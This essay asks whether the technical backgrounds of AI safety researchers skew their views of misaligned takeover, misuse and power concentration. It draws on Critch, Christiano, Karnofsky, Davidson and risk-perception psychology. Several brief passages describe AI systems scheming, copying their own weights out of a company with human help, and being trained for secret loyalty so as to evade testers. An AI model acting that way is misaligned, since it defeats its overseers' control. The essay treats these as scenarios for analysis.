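# Do the backgrounds of AI safety researchers bias their views of AI risk?

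## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophes from which humanity would not recover. Many AI safety researchers trained in mathematics or computer science. The field's best-known subject is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Technical researchers do safety work that consists of mathematics, machine learning or software engineering. Policy researchers work on laws, institutions, strategy or international agreements for AI (surveys also call this group "governance" or "strategy"). People in another branch, AI security, protect AI systems, the computers they run on and their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, sabotage and intrusion.

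No branch covers the whole problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, lists both technical obstacles, such as how little anyone understands about the inner workings of models, and institutional ones, such as developers' incentive to keep important information to themselves. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's technical plans and call them "only half of the picture", the other half being governance.

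Some critics think the backgrounds of AI safety researchers have skewed the field's judgement. They argue that because so many researchers have technical skills, and because much of the early money went to technical research, the field overrates the danger it has the skills to work on, AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. They also think it underrates dangers that call for political, legal or security skills. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found that many held the "traditional" view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. More of them dissented from this view than expected, so the tendency the critics describe is contested within the field.

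### What a risk allocation divides

A person's risk allocation is how they divide their estimate of the total chance of an AI catastrophe, say 25%, among the possible causes. Three causes matter most to this dispute. Misaligned takeover means AI systems pursuing unintended goals take control from humans. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to cause great harm, for example by making a biological weapon with its help. Power concentration means a small group uses AI to gain extreme and lasting control over everyone else.

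Other sources divide AI risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The two headings under systemic risks are labour markets and human autonomy, and power concentration has no heading of its own. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, lists power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and catastrophic AI misuse as separate problems.

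Power concentration is worth treating separately from misuse. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the intent of its developer. By that definition, the heads of an AI company who used their own systems to seize control of a country would not be committing misuse, because the developer would have intended the harm.

The categories also overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company, and they say that their risk areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. This overlap is harmless when planning defences, but it complicates adding up probabilities, because two people who expect exactly the same events may classify the mixed cases differently and so appear to disagree.

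Misjudging how much of the total risk comes from each source could do practical damage even if the estimate of the total were right. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AI poses catastrophic risks. They also argue that AI that does what people want creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. If they are right, people who underestimate misuse's share of the total will tend to support work that makes misuse more likely.

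### The drunkard and the boy with the hammer

The usual shorthand for this criticism is the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to search instead of where the thing is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, traced the joke back to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924.

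The American philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to the philosophy of science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He thought that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled a good deal of work in the behavioural sciences. The same book contains his "law of the instrument", in which a small boy given a hammer finds that everything he meets needs pounding. Kaplan added that scientists tend to formulate problems so that the solution requires the techniques they happen to be good at, a passage Weick quoted in a chapter on laboratory experiments with organisations.

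The drunkard and the boy illustrate different errors, though people often cite them as if they made the same point. The drunkard knows his keys are in the park, and says so when asked, but he searches somewhere else. The boy's hammer has given him false beliefs about the things around him. A researcher could search in the wrong place, as the drunkard does, without having false beliefs about the world.

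The joke is also unfair to most real searches, because there is no chance of finding the keys under the lamp. Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks the chance of misaligned takeover is zero. When something might be in either of two places, a sensible searcher considers how likely it is to be in each and how easy it would be to find there, and may reasonably start under the lamp. John Wentworth uses the story in *The Field of AI Alignment* to criticize alignment researchers for choosing the easy problems within their own subject, but he grants that those problems could turn out to be the right ones.

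### Choosing work and judging a danger

The criticism combines three claims: people work on risks that suit their skills, they therefore think more about those risks, and they therefore judge them more probable. Only the third describes a bias in views of risk. People in nearly every profession do work that suits their skills, and this is mostly good. Thinking more about one danger may leave gaps in people's knowledge of other dangers, but they may be aware of those gaps and allow for them when estimating probabilities.

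A researcher can have good reason to work on one risk while thinking another more likely. In an invented example, an engineer puts misaligned takeover at 10% and power concentration at 15%, and thinks the two outcomes equally bad. Over a career in alignment, she could remove one hundredth of the takeover risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Over a career on power concentration, where her skills are less useful, she could remove one five-hundredth of that risk, or 0.03 points. She should therefore work on alignment, even though she thinks power concentration is more likely. She would have to put power concentration at 50% for the two choices to be equally good.

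Now suppose that a lawyer holds exactly the same probabilities and has the opposite strengths.

| Danger | Chance, in both their views | The engineer could remove | The lawyer could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 10% | 1/100 of it: 0.10 points | 1/500 of it: 0.02 points |
| Power concentration | 15% | 1/500 of it: 0.03 points | 1/100 of it: 0.15 points |

The lawyer should work on power concentration. Someone who saw only their jobs would conclude that the two disagreed about the danger, even though their estimates of it are identical. So even a lopsided count of how many people work on each problem is poor evidence of what those people believe.

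The engineer shows a bias only if her estimates change without relevant evidence. Suppose that after ten years in alignment she puts misaligned takeover at 18% and power concentration at 7%, having seen no evidence in that time that bears on either. Her total is still 25%, but takeover's share of it has risen from 40% to 72%. A questionnaire that covered only the overall chance of an AI catastrophe would have missed the change.

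The plan by Shah and colleagues is a real example of the difference, because it leaves out two dangers for different reasons. They set aside "mistakes", in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, largely because they think severe harm is significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. They also set aside "structural risks", which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to a single one of them would have prevented. They don't claim that these risks are unlikely. They call them "a much bigger category" and say that an AI developer is badly placed to deal with them, since the remedy is often a new norm or institution. Leaving structural risks out of the plan is therefore not a sign of low concern about them.

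The fractions in the engineer's sum are as doubtful as the probabilities. They express tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of work would make on a problem, and nobody can measure that well when few people have worked on the problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, only a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on AI-driven power concentration, which makes it hard to tell how tractable the problem is. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic, calling the centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. A technical researcher might well underestimate what lawyers and diplomats could achieve. That professional bias would affect where people and money go without changing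 the researcher's risk allocation.

### The four links

Backgrounds distort views of risk in the way the critics describe only if skills determine who joins the field, funders pay for a particular agenda, people's work follows from both, and their estimates of the risk follow from their work. Any one of these conditions could be false even if the others were true.

*Recruitment by skill.* Much of the field's recruiting and money has come through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. The critics suppose that recruiters looked for mathematical and programming talent and so filled the field with people who had it. Records showing that lawyers, political scientists and security specialists joined in comparable numbers would count against this. So would life histories in which people worried about AI before they acquired technical skills. For example,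 a philosophy student might become alarmed about takeover by misaligned AI and then learn machine learning to do something about it. The student's belief would have led to the technical background, but a survey of qualifications would not distinguish the student from a programmer who had the skills first.

One suggestion is that funders favoured technical research agendas. Grant records showing similar sums for policy and security would be evidence against this. Funders may have offered money for policy work but found few competent applicants, in which case the shortage of people would explain the spending. Or they may have compared the dangers carefully before choosing, so that their spending reflects a view about risk, possibly a correct one.

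*Work follows skills and funding.* This link looks the safest, since people tend to do what they can do and what someone will pay for. But technical skills apply to more than one danger. Shah and colleagues' plan against misuse includes training models to refuse harmful requests, building classifiers that detect dangerous use, and securing the systems that hold model weights, and a machine learning engineer could contribute to any of these. If technical researchers move easily between alignment, misuse and security as needs change, then a technical background does not commit anyone to working on misaligned takeover. Frequent moves from technical research into policy would weaken the link further.

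*Probabilities that follow the work.* Even if everything above is true, the engineer's odds could still be honest and undistorted. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), Andrew Critch suggests how someone's work might affect their estimates. People often ignore a problem until it looks solvable, and may even believe that it does not exist. Evidence against the link would be that technical and policy researchers divide the risk in the same way, or that people keep their old estimates when they change jobs. The effect could also run in the opposite direction from the one critics expect. An alignment researcher who sees the work going well might come to think takeover less likely than outsiders do.

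Even a clear gap between the views of technical and policy researchers would not establish its cause, because a gap can arise without anyone changing their mind. This can happen through a selection effect, which is a difference between a group's average view and the wider population's that comes from who joins and who stays. Imagine 1,000 computer science graduates, 100 of whom put the probability of misaligned takeover at 20% and 900 at 2%. Their average is 3.8%. If 50 of the first group and 10 of the second go into AI safety, the average among the recruits is 17%, more than four times as high, though none of them has changed their estimate.

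A recruiter who instead picked the best programmers among the 1,000 and ignored their opinions would get a group averaging about 3.8%, if skill and worry were unrelated. Recruiting by skill can therefore tilt a field's risk views only if skill and worry already go together, or if the work itself changes people's views afterwards.

A training effect is a change in a person's view that comes from what they studied or work on. Someone who spends five years testing AI systems learns things about them that a lawyer does not know, and some of what they learn ought to move their estimate. The change is a bias to the extent that it comes from something unrelated to the size of the danger, such as familiarity, professional pride or the company of like-minded colleagues. Since nobody knows the true probability of any of these catastrophes, researchers cannot detect a bias by comparing estimates with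 the right answer and have to look for its causes. In the most informative study, researchers would ask the same people for their risk allocation before they entered the field and again some years later, along with what they had learned in between.

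## Who says the field has this blind spot, and what do others answer?

Much of the criticism comes from inside the field. AI researcher Andrew Critch published *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* on LessWrong, the web forum of the rationality community. Members of this community try to reason more accurately, and many are also involved in effective altruism. Critch had been trying to interest people in how many powerful AI systems, working for many different people, would compete and bargain with each other. He found LessWrong's readers harder to persuade than AI researchers with no ties to either community. More than one reader told him privately that this reflected badly on the topic, or on the researchers who cared about it, because people on LessWrong reason so carefully. Critch concluded instead that the rationality and effective altruism communities had become "systematically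 biased" to ignore power.

### Critch's five causes

Critch gives five causes and labels the evidence for each, most of which is personal experience or speculation.

The earliest source of the blind spot was deliberate silence. For a time, influential people in the rationality community avoided discussing whose values a powerful AI system would serve, because they feared the question would set companies and governments against each other. Critch sometimes kept quiet for the same reason. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) once accounted for a large share of public discussion of AI's future. Yudkowsky recalled having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose every time someone asked "Friendly to who?", and he partly blamed Elon Musk for destroying it. Critch thinks the silence may have made sense then but serves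 no purpose now that companies and states are openly competing. The people who began the silence plainly took struggles over AI seriously, since they kept quiet to avoid provoking them, but newcomers would have found that the field's writing left the subject out.

Critch also blames impatience, including his own. As a graduate student between about 2010 and 2013, he tried to tell fellow students that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they often answered by asking who would get to decide how safe it should be. He felt the question changed the subject, and he came to resist people who raised it. By 2015 he had decided that conflicts among the people with a stake in AI would affect the risk of catastrophe, even at a technical level. When he said so, he met the same resistance.

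A dislike of politics may also contribute to the blind spot. LessWrong's users often cite *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an essay that opens by warning that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Critch counted 32 well-rated posts that refer to it. Although the essay does not tell anyone to be apolitical, readers who distrust their own judgement may avoid politics, get no practice at discussing it and become worse at it. At least five members whom Critch respected told him that they found it difficult to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them. The community would then attract people who dislike politics and put off people who don't, and a distaste for politics need not go with technical skill.

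MIRI's 2015 technical research agenda reflects a mathematical habit. Critch associates the agenda with the case of one AI system (the agent) serving one person (the principal), and he does not object to starting there. Any good graduate education in mathematics, he says, teaches people to approach a confusing subject through its simplest nontrivial example. He speculates that the trouble came later, when well-known AI researchers such as Andrew Ng were comparing fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. MIRI's friends may have defended its framing so hard that they never got to the more complicated cases.

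The last tendency Critch describes is to disbelieve in problems that do not yet look solvable, which he had seen work against MIRI. Sceptics would ask what a solution to alignment would look like and, when nobody could tell them, decide that alignment was "not a real problem" instead of a difficult one. He thinks the problem of building AI that helps people cooperate was in a similar position in 2021. Experiments can test whether solvability affects judgement in this way, but Critch relies on his own recollections. The idea also fits poorly with the founders of the field, who worried about alignment for years with no solution in sight.

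Very little of Critch's account depends on what anyone studied. Only the preference for a simple starting case comes from mathematical training, and people without that training could have picked up the rest by spending enough time on LessWrong. The account therefore supports the claim that the field has a blind spot much better than the claim that technical backgrounds caused it. It is also mostly about what people attend to, and only the point about solutions involves a false belief.

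Some commenters on the post offered simpler explanations. One thought that fewer people in almost any field work on problems with several parties because those problems are harder. Another thought it very important both to stop AI systems from acquiring unintended goals and to work out how people will deploy AI in a competitive world, and that neither problem was close to being solved. This commenter worked on unintended goals because they had nothing intelligent to say about deployment. A third knew that power mattered but had chosen to specialise in technical alignment and leave the rest to governance researchers. The last two resemble the engineer in the earlier example, whose choice of job didn't show how likely she thought each risk was.

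### Studying conflict and shifting power

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments on *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*. He doubted that the community neglected these problems more than other people in AI did. He roughly estimated that less than 2% of NeurIPS 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences, dealt with situations involving more than one AI system, compared with 10 to 20% among effective altruists and rationalists. He counted topics such as game theory between AI systems, bargaining, alignment schemes with several principals, and AI designs that could give assurances to other organisations. He added that these communities were nearly as interested in governance as in technical alignment.

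Christiano made clear that his percentages are guesses, and they compare unlike things. Most papers at a machine learning conference are about making systems work better, so nearly any group that worries about AI's effect on the world would exceed 2%. The work he counted is largely about how AI systems might deal with each other. A community could spend a fifth of its time on that and none on whether a president might use AI to stay in office for life. His figures are a fair answer to Critch's complaint about many systems with many owners, but they are weak evidence about attention to power concentration.

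Christiano also thought that Critch had conflated two activities: studying how conflicts work and how they stop everyone from getting things they all want, and working out how to shift power from one group to another and acting on the conclusions. In his view, alignment researchers study conflict a great deal but avoid trying to shift power, and the causes Critch gave mostly explain why they avoid it. *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, for instance, mainly warns against doing politics, and readers can heed it while still thinking about how other people's politics might destroy the world.

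Christiano's own avoidance was deliberate. He preferred to work on outcomes that benefit everyone, and especially on preventing catastrophes in which nobody gets what they want. He also wanted to protect alignment as a subject, because in his experience arguments about who should have power derailed conversations about it perhaps ten times as often as discussions of conflict did. The wider academic and industrial community was also finding it harder to resist the pressure to have those arguments. He didn't mind if plenty of people worked on shifting power, provided that others could work on alignment separately.

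Critch granted that the community thinks about these matters more than the average AI researcher does, but he thought it should be compared with the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power. He argued that those people will shape the future, and that the community does badly next to them and tends to disdain their skills. He suspected that the cause was a fear of manipulation. People who experience struggles for power as manipulation avoid taking part in them, and eventually stop thinking about how they go. He was more confident that the weakness existed than he was in any explanation for it.

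Critch's comparison is better for deciding whose forecast of a coup to trust, because a group can know more than the average engineer and still know far too little. But a lack of skill does not by itself make an estimate too low, since someone who knows nothing about military politics could also overestimate the chance of a coup. The weakness Critch describes would lead people to underestimate the risk of power concentration only if those who avoid thinking about a danger also judge it less likely. That may well be true, but the only evidence for it in the exchange is Critch's experience.

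### Past neglect of policy

Some of the 17 experts McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 thought the field had been wrong to neglect politics. Three said it had underestimated what public support and legislation could achieve. According to them, most people in AI safety long considered governance a dead end and hoped to solve the technical problems themselves, then have the developers of the first human-level AI adopt the solutions. Jamie Bernardi, one of the interviewees, attributed this to rationalists' mistrust of governments, doubts about whether societies can coordinate, and dislike of consensus views.

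Holly Elmore, who favours campaigning among the public, came closest to saying that people's skills distort their judgement. She thought that people in AI safety unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical and had convinced themselves that the best way to save the world was work they enjoyed. Two interviewees complained that the field's computer scientists and mathematicians undervalue other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, gave the example of "human values". She said that technical researchers often assume everybody can agree on some norms, while social scientists see norms as the product of people's dealings with each other, which nobody could write down as a fixed list.

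These complaints are about remedies, and someone could accept all of them without changing which risks they prioritise. Elmore, for example, would like governments to be able to order data centres to shut down if an AI system tried to seize power, which is a political remedy for takeover by a misaligned AI. Researchers who start paying attention to politics may look for political remedies for the danger they already feared most.

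Richard Ngo, whom McLean also interviewed, made almost the opposite criticism to Critch's. He thought the AI safety field was too inclined to seek power. In his view, it tried to raise large sums and gain influence in companies and governments, kept information secret, and favoured people who shared its worries when giving out jobs and grants. He thought this had made many outsiders deeply distrust the field. He wanted it to earn legitimacy by being open, informing the public and putting competence first. He also wanted it to focus less on what individuals can achieve and more on helping the world solve the problem collectively.

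Ngo's and Critch's criticisms can both be right, though they appear to conflict. A movement can work hard to gain influence so that its technical ideas are adopted, yet give little thought to how power works or how its conduct looks to others. If both are right, the field needs better thinking about politics more than it needs more political activity.

Only three of the 17 interviewees raised policy, but McLean asked an open question about mistakes, so others may have agreed without thinking to mention it. His sample is also skewed. He chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, all of them took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The neglect also seems to have largely ended by the time of the interviews, since seven interviewees named regulation as one way AI safety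 might prevent a disaster, compared with eight who named technical solutions.

Some of the old priorities may have reflected what was possible at the time. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical research to McLean, saying that when MIRI did much of it, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. The same could be true of policy. Bernardi thinks ChatGPT caused the rush of interest among policymakers. Before that, a campaign for legislation might have found few people willing to listen.

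Eight interviewees thought the field too insular. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, discusses the same theme. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much AI safety research. The article describes researchers and funders who work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and are often friends, housemates or couples. It also quotes a paper about "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that worried researchers "may be naturally prone to over-interpret" what they see as evidence of rogue behaviour, and compares them with scientists who studied language in apes some fifty years ago.

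Unlike a neglect of policy, this mechanism would directly raise estimates of the risk of misaligned takeover. It has little to do with technical training. A worried philosopher with worried friends would be as likely as a worried programmer to over-interpret an ambiguous experiment, and perhaps more likely, because the philosopher would know less about what else could have produced the result.

### Reasons for putting misalignment first

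Some people have considered the other dangers at length and still rank misalignment first. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains why in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. His list also includes power imbalances, the first uses of advanced AI, the legal status of digital minds, policies and norms that might outlast rapid technological change, and the speed of that change.

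He imagines AI that does hundreds of years' worth of research in a few months. A country that got such AI slightly before its rivals could end up with technology centuries ahead of theirs. He thinks it matters enormously who leads, but he fears that people generally overrate this concern about power compared with misaligned AI.

One reason is that he expects misaligned AI unless people take specific steps to prevent it, and he thinks prevention is far from straightforward. His other reasons are about what anyone could usefully do. He finds it hard to give an answer today about which digital minds should have rights that would hold up in a radically different world. He also finds it hard to tell who would make good decisions with enormous power. Encouraging the United States to get ahead could lead to a government project that races forward with little caution and provokes other countries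 into starting their own.

Critch might recognise here the habit of setting aside problems that have no solution in sight. But Karnofsky does not conclude that those problems are unreal, and he says a huge range of risks get too little attention. He also thinks people are biased in the other direction. In his view, they get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about sparing everyone a disaster caused by sloppy design, and they are too confident that they know who the good guys are. If he is right, outsiders may overrate the importance of power struggles, and their disagreement with the field would be poor evidence that the field underrates it.

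Karnofsky's post does have a gap where Critch would expect one. He discusses power mainly as a contest between countries, coalitions and companies. He mentions that AI capabilities might end up in the hands of a few, but he discusses rule by a single person or small group only in an appendix about the long-run future. There he calls it "a live risk" but deliberately ignores the special role AI might play.

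Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Forethought institute, works on that role. He wrote a report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he ranked such coups as the second most important danger of advanced AI, behind takeover by AI systems. Given how neglected coups are, though, he thought they were the more important of the two for the next person deciding what to work on. So even a specialist in power concentration may rank the dangers in the traditional order.

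Davidson ranked coups above terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons, though he said he had not thought about that comparison in depth. He argued that many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI by default. Very few people want to kill everybody, he said, and almost everyone with influence has a reason to stop those who do.

His account of how a coup might work also bears on whether technical researchers have the wrong skills for studying power. A head of state who wants to overthrow a constitution today needs soldiers to cooperate, and in a country like the United States most would refuse. Robots built to obey the head of state would remove that obstacle. The leaders of an AI company would have to be more devious. They might train their systems to be secretly loyal to them, but would then have to get those systems past outside testers and their own staff.

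Detecting an AI system's secret loyalty is a machine learning problem, and it closely resembles detecting hidden unintended goals. Many alignment researchers could therefore work on preventing coups without learning a new field. If they have been slow to do so, a dislike of politics looks like a better explanation than a lack of suitable skills.

### Carey's dilemma

The charge that technical people flatter themselves predates Critch's post by several years. In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that programmers at an effective altruism conference had talked one another into believing that research in their own subject was the best way to help humanity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised his view that the dominance of white men from the technology industry was drawing the movement away from global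 poverty and towards worrying about an AI apocalypse.

Ryan Carey replied, in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, that people who try to reduce the risk "can't win", because critics call them uninformed if they are not computer scientists and self-promoting if they are. Carey described the field as a healthy mixture of computer scientists and others, and thought that its leading figures had worked to overcome their biases. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and switched to making it safe. Nick Bostrom began as a philosopher. Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI, and came to share Yudkowsky's concern only when he took a sabbatical.

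*Facing AI extinction* (2023), by an AI researcher, describes colleagues who were too quick to dismiss worried outsiders as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, even though AI researchers were often themselves ignorant of the arguments.

Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, made Carey's argument at greater length. If the people most worried about AI were chefs, musicians and copy editors, hardly anyone would find them more persuasive than computer scientists because they had nothing to gain. A critic who discounts experts because they have a stake in the issue, and everyone else because they lack expertise, has ruled out everyone's opinion.

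Wiblin also disputed the facts, writing that the first people to worry about AI risk were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists were relatively slow to become concerned. He himself had been studying genetics and economics. He wrote that the belief was not flattering either, since most of the early worriers saw no clear path to a solution and did not think they were qualified to look for one. A commenter on the post added that computer scientists could find more money and glory in ordinary companies than in AI risk research, so they would benefit more from believing that the best way to help was to earn a high salary and give some of it away.

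These are one participant's recollections, and he was defending his own circle. They also describe the first people in the field, but those who joined later, when there were salaries and research programmes, had less reason to feel helpless and might have found a flattering belief easier to hold.

Wiblin's dilemma works against anyone who makes both complaints. It works less well against a critic who makes only one, and the two complaints are compatible. A builder who recommends a new roof knows more about roofs than the owner's neighbour does, and he also stands to gain from the work. The owner can believe him up to a point, then ask a surveyor who doesn't sell roofs. A critic of AI safety researchers can avoid the dilemma by listening to the nearest equivalent of the surveyor, a machine learning researcher who works on something other than safety. Such researchers aren't disinterested either,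 but their careers in AI give them a reason to play down the risk rather than exaggerate it.

Another commenter on Wiblin's post found a larger gap in the reply. Matthews may have meant that computer scientists are biased about the solution, and too readily favor more computer science research over political lobbying. Someone can fully agree that AI is dangerous and still suspect that programmers exaggerate how much programming can help. The commenter also saw possible answers to this version of the criticism. Some people had worked on things other than computer science, it often makes sense to stick to what one knows, and AI risk may need technical research more than most problems do.

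The reply is weakest on how the total risk divides among its causes. Wiblin compares AI with nuclear weapons and says the first people to raise the alarm about those were probably close to the relevant physics, because nobody else could have known. But physicists knew whether a bomb would work and had no special insight into which governments would use one. Similarly, someone who understands how training can give an AI system unintended goals is no better than a historian, and probably worse, at judging whether a general would use AI to take power. Such expertise might even produce the lopsided division of risk that critics complain of, if people feel certain about the danger they understand and vague about the others.

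When Matthews asked whether advanced AI might be merely a tool with no aims of its own, Carey did at least acknowledge that a powerful enough tool would still let one human "wield power over all others". He thought preventing that would take both technical research and other kinds of work. He gave this danger one sentence before turning to how to define friendliness in a machine.

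## Can training change how someone judges a risk?

The people who argue about the field's blind spot rely mostly on their own experience. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied in other fields whether people's knowledge and work change what they think is likely. One of the most useful experiments was about cars that won't start.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show the ways something could go wrong, with the failure at the top and the main kinds of cause branching off below it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave each person one version of a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". A shorter version left out the starting system, ignition and mischief. Each person estimated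 how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on their diagram.

Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make those causes of car trouble any less likely, so people with the shorter tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gave the results for students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average.

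| Share of starting failures | Students, full tree | Students, short tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | not on the tree | 38% | not on the tree |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |

The students should have raised "all other problems" from 8% to 47% but raised it only to 14%, and gave most of the difference to the causes they were shown. The mechanics should have reached 44% but reached only 22%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students about a sixth. But only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and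 16 with the short one, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Either way, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing, despite years of repairing cars.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failure less likely overall. Someone who forgets a danger may therefore overestimate the remembered dangers' share of the total risk and underestimate the total.

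Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can fail. People may not think of causes they haven't been shown (availability). They may be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, and put a missing one under a heading they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility), which would be sensible if that person was competent. A newcomer to AI safety who takes the main dangers from the field's reading lists is showing the same kind of trust. This third explanation doesn't apply to the senior researchers who wrote those lists.

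Engineers sometimes overlook the people around a machine. Slovic and colleagues list common ways experts overlook or misjudge paths to disaster, and one is failing to consider human error. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed what the reactor was doing. A second is failing to foresee how people will respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss can rise. These cases resemble the critics' charge against AI safety more closely than the car example does, because the missing branch is human behaviour. However, the psychologists picked these examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how often engineers make this mistake or whether other professions make it less often.

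### One danger in several pieces

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. When causes of death were equally common, people tended to give higher estimates for those that two local newspapers reported more often, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. Readers' interests may also influence what newspapers print, so the psychologists did not conclude that the newspapers had misled their readers.

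They also suggested that merely discussing an unlikely hazard could make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. Their example was research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genetic material from different organisms. Leading scientists drew public attention to a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms, and soon regretted it as speculation spread and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. An alignment researcher who spends every working day on scenarios in which AI systems take over will find them easy to imagine, as will a novelist who writes about them.

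Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, worked out a formal account of how descriptions affect probabilities. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some degree of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions. When someone divides a description into more specific possibilities (Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking), the pieces usually have more support between them than the original had. Unpacking A therefore makes A seem more likely, and unpacking B makes A seem less likely, though the events themselves have not changed.

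Suppose a researcher is estimating the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will be a misaligned takeover. If takeover has a support of 2 and "some other cause" has 8, her estimate is 2/10, or 20%. She then divides takeover into a sudden seizure of power, a slow loss of control and a system that copies itself onto outside computers. If these have a combined support of 3, her estimate rises to 3/11, or 27%. If she had instead left takeover whole and divided the other causes, raising their support to 10, her estimate would have fallen to 2/12, or 17%.

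A field that has spent years distinguishing kinds of takeover while treating power concentration as a single item might make this error on a large scale. But the headings seem to matter more than the detail under them. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the branches of their car diagram had only small effects, whereas splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives power concentration no heading of its own, and that choice may affect readers' estimates more than anything written under the headings it has.

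Support theory also doesn't settle which estimate is best. An experienced mechanic can list more reasons for a car not to start than a student can, and most of them are real. People often underestimate a danger when it is described vaguely, and dividing it into specific cases may correct the mistake. If a list covers some dangers in more detail than others, the remedy is to describe the neglected ones just as carefully. It may also help to ask for frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Koehler found that the estimates for the parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole, but by a smaller amount when people judged how often something happens. Frequencies are hard to ask for, though, when a catastrophe could happen only once.

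### Biologists, physicists and economists

These experiments changed people's answers within minutes, whereas the critics of AI safety have in mind an effect that builds up over a career. The closest evidence comes from surveys of scientists in different disciplines. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared how 1,011 scientists and engineers perceived environmental risks, particularly those of nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk overall and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. The differences were statistically significant, but even modest differences can be significant in a sample this large.

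Scientists at universities and in state and local government also saw more nuclear risk than those who worked for federal organisations, for private laboratories or as business consultants, whatever their field. People may adopt the outlook of their workplace, or they may avoid workplaces whose outlook they dislike. A later paper, *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, also found that women scientists saw substantially more nuclear risk than men, and that differences in scientific training did not explain this. The effects of gender and field added together, so the gap between fields was not simply the result of more women working in one of them.

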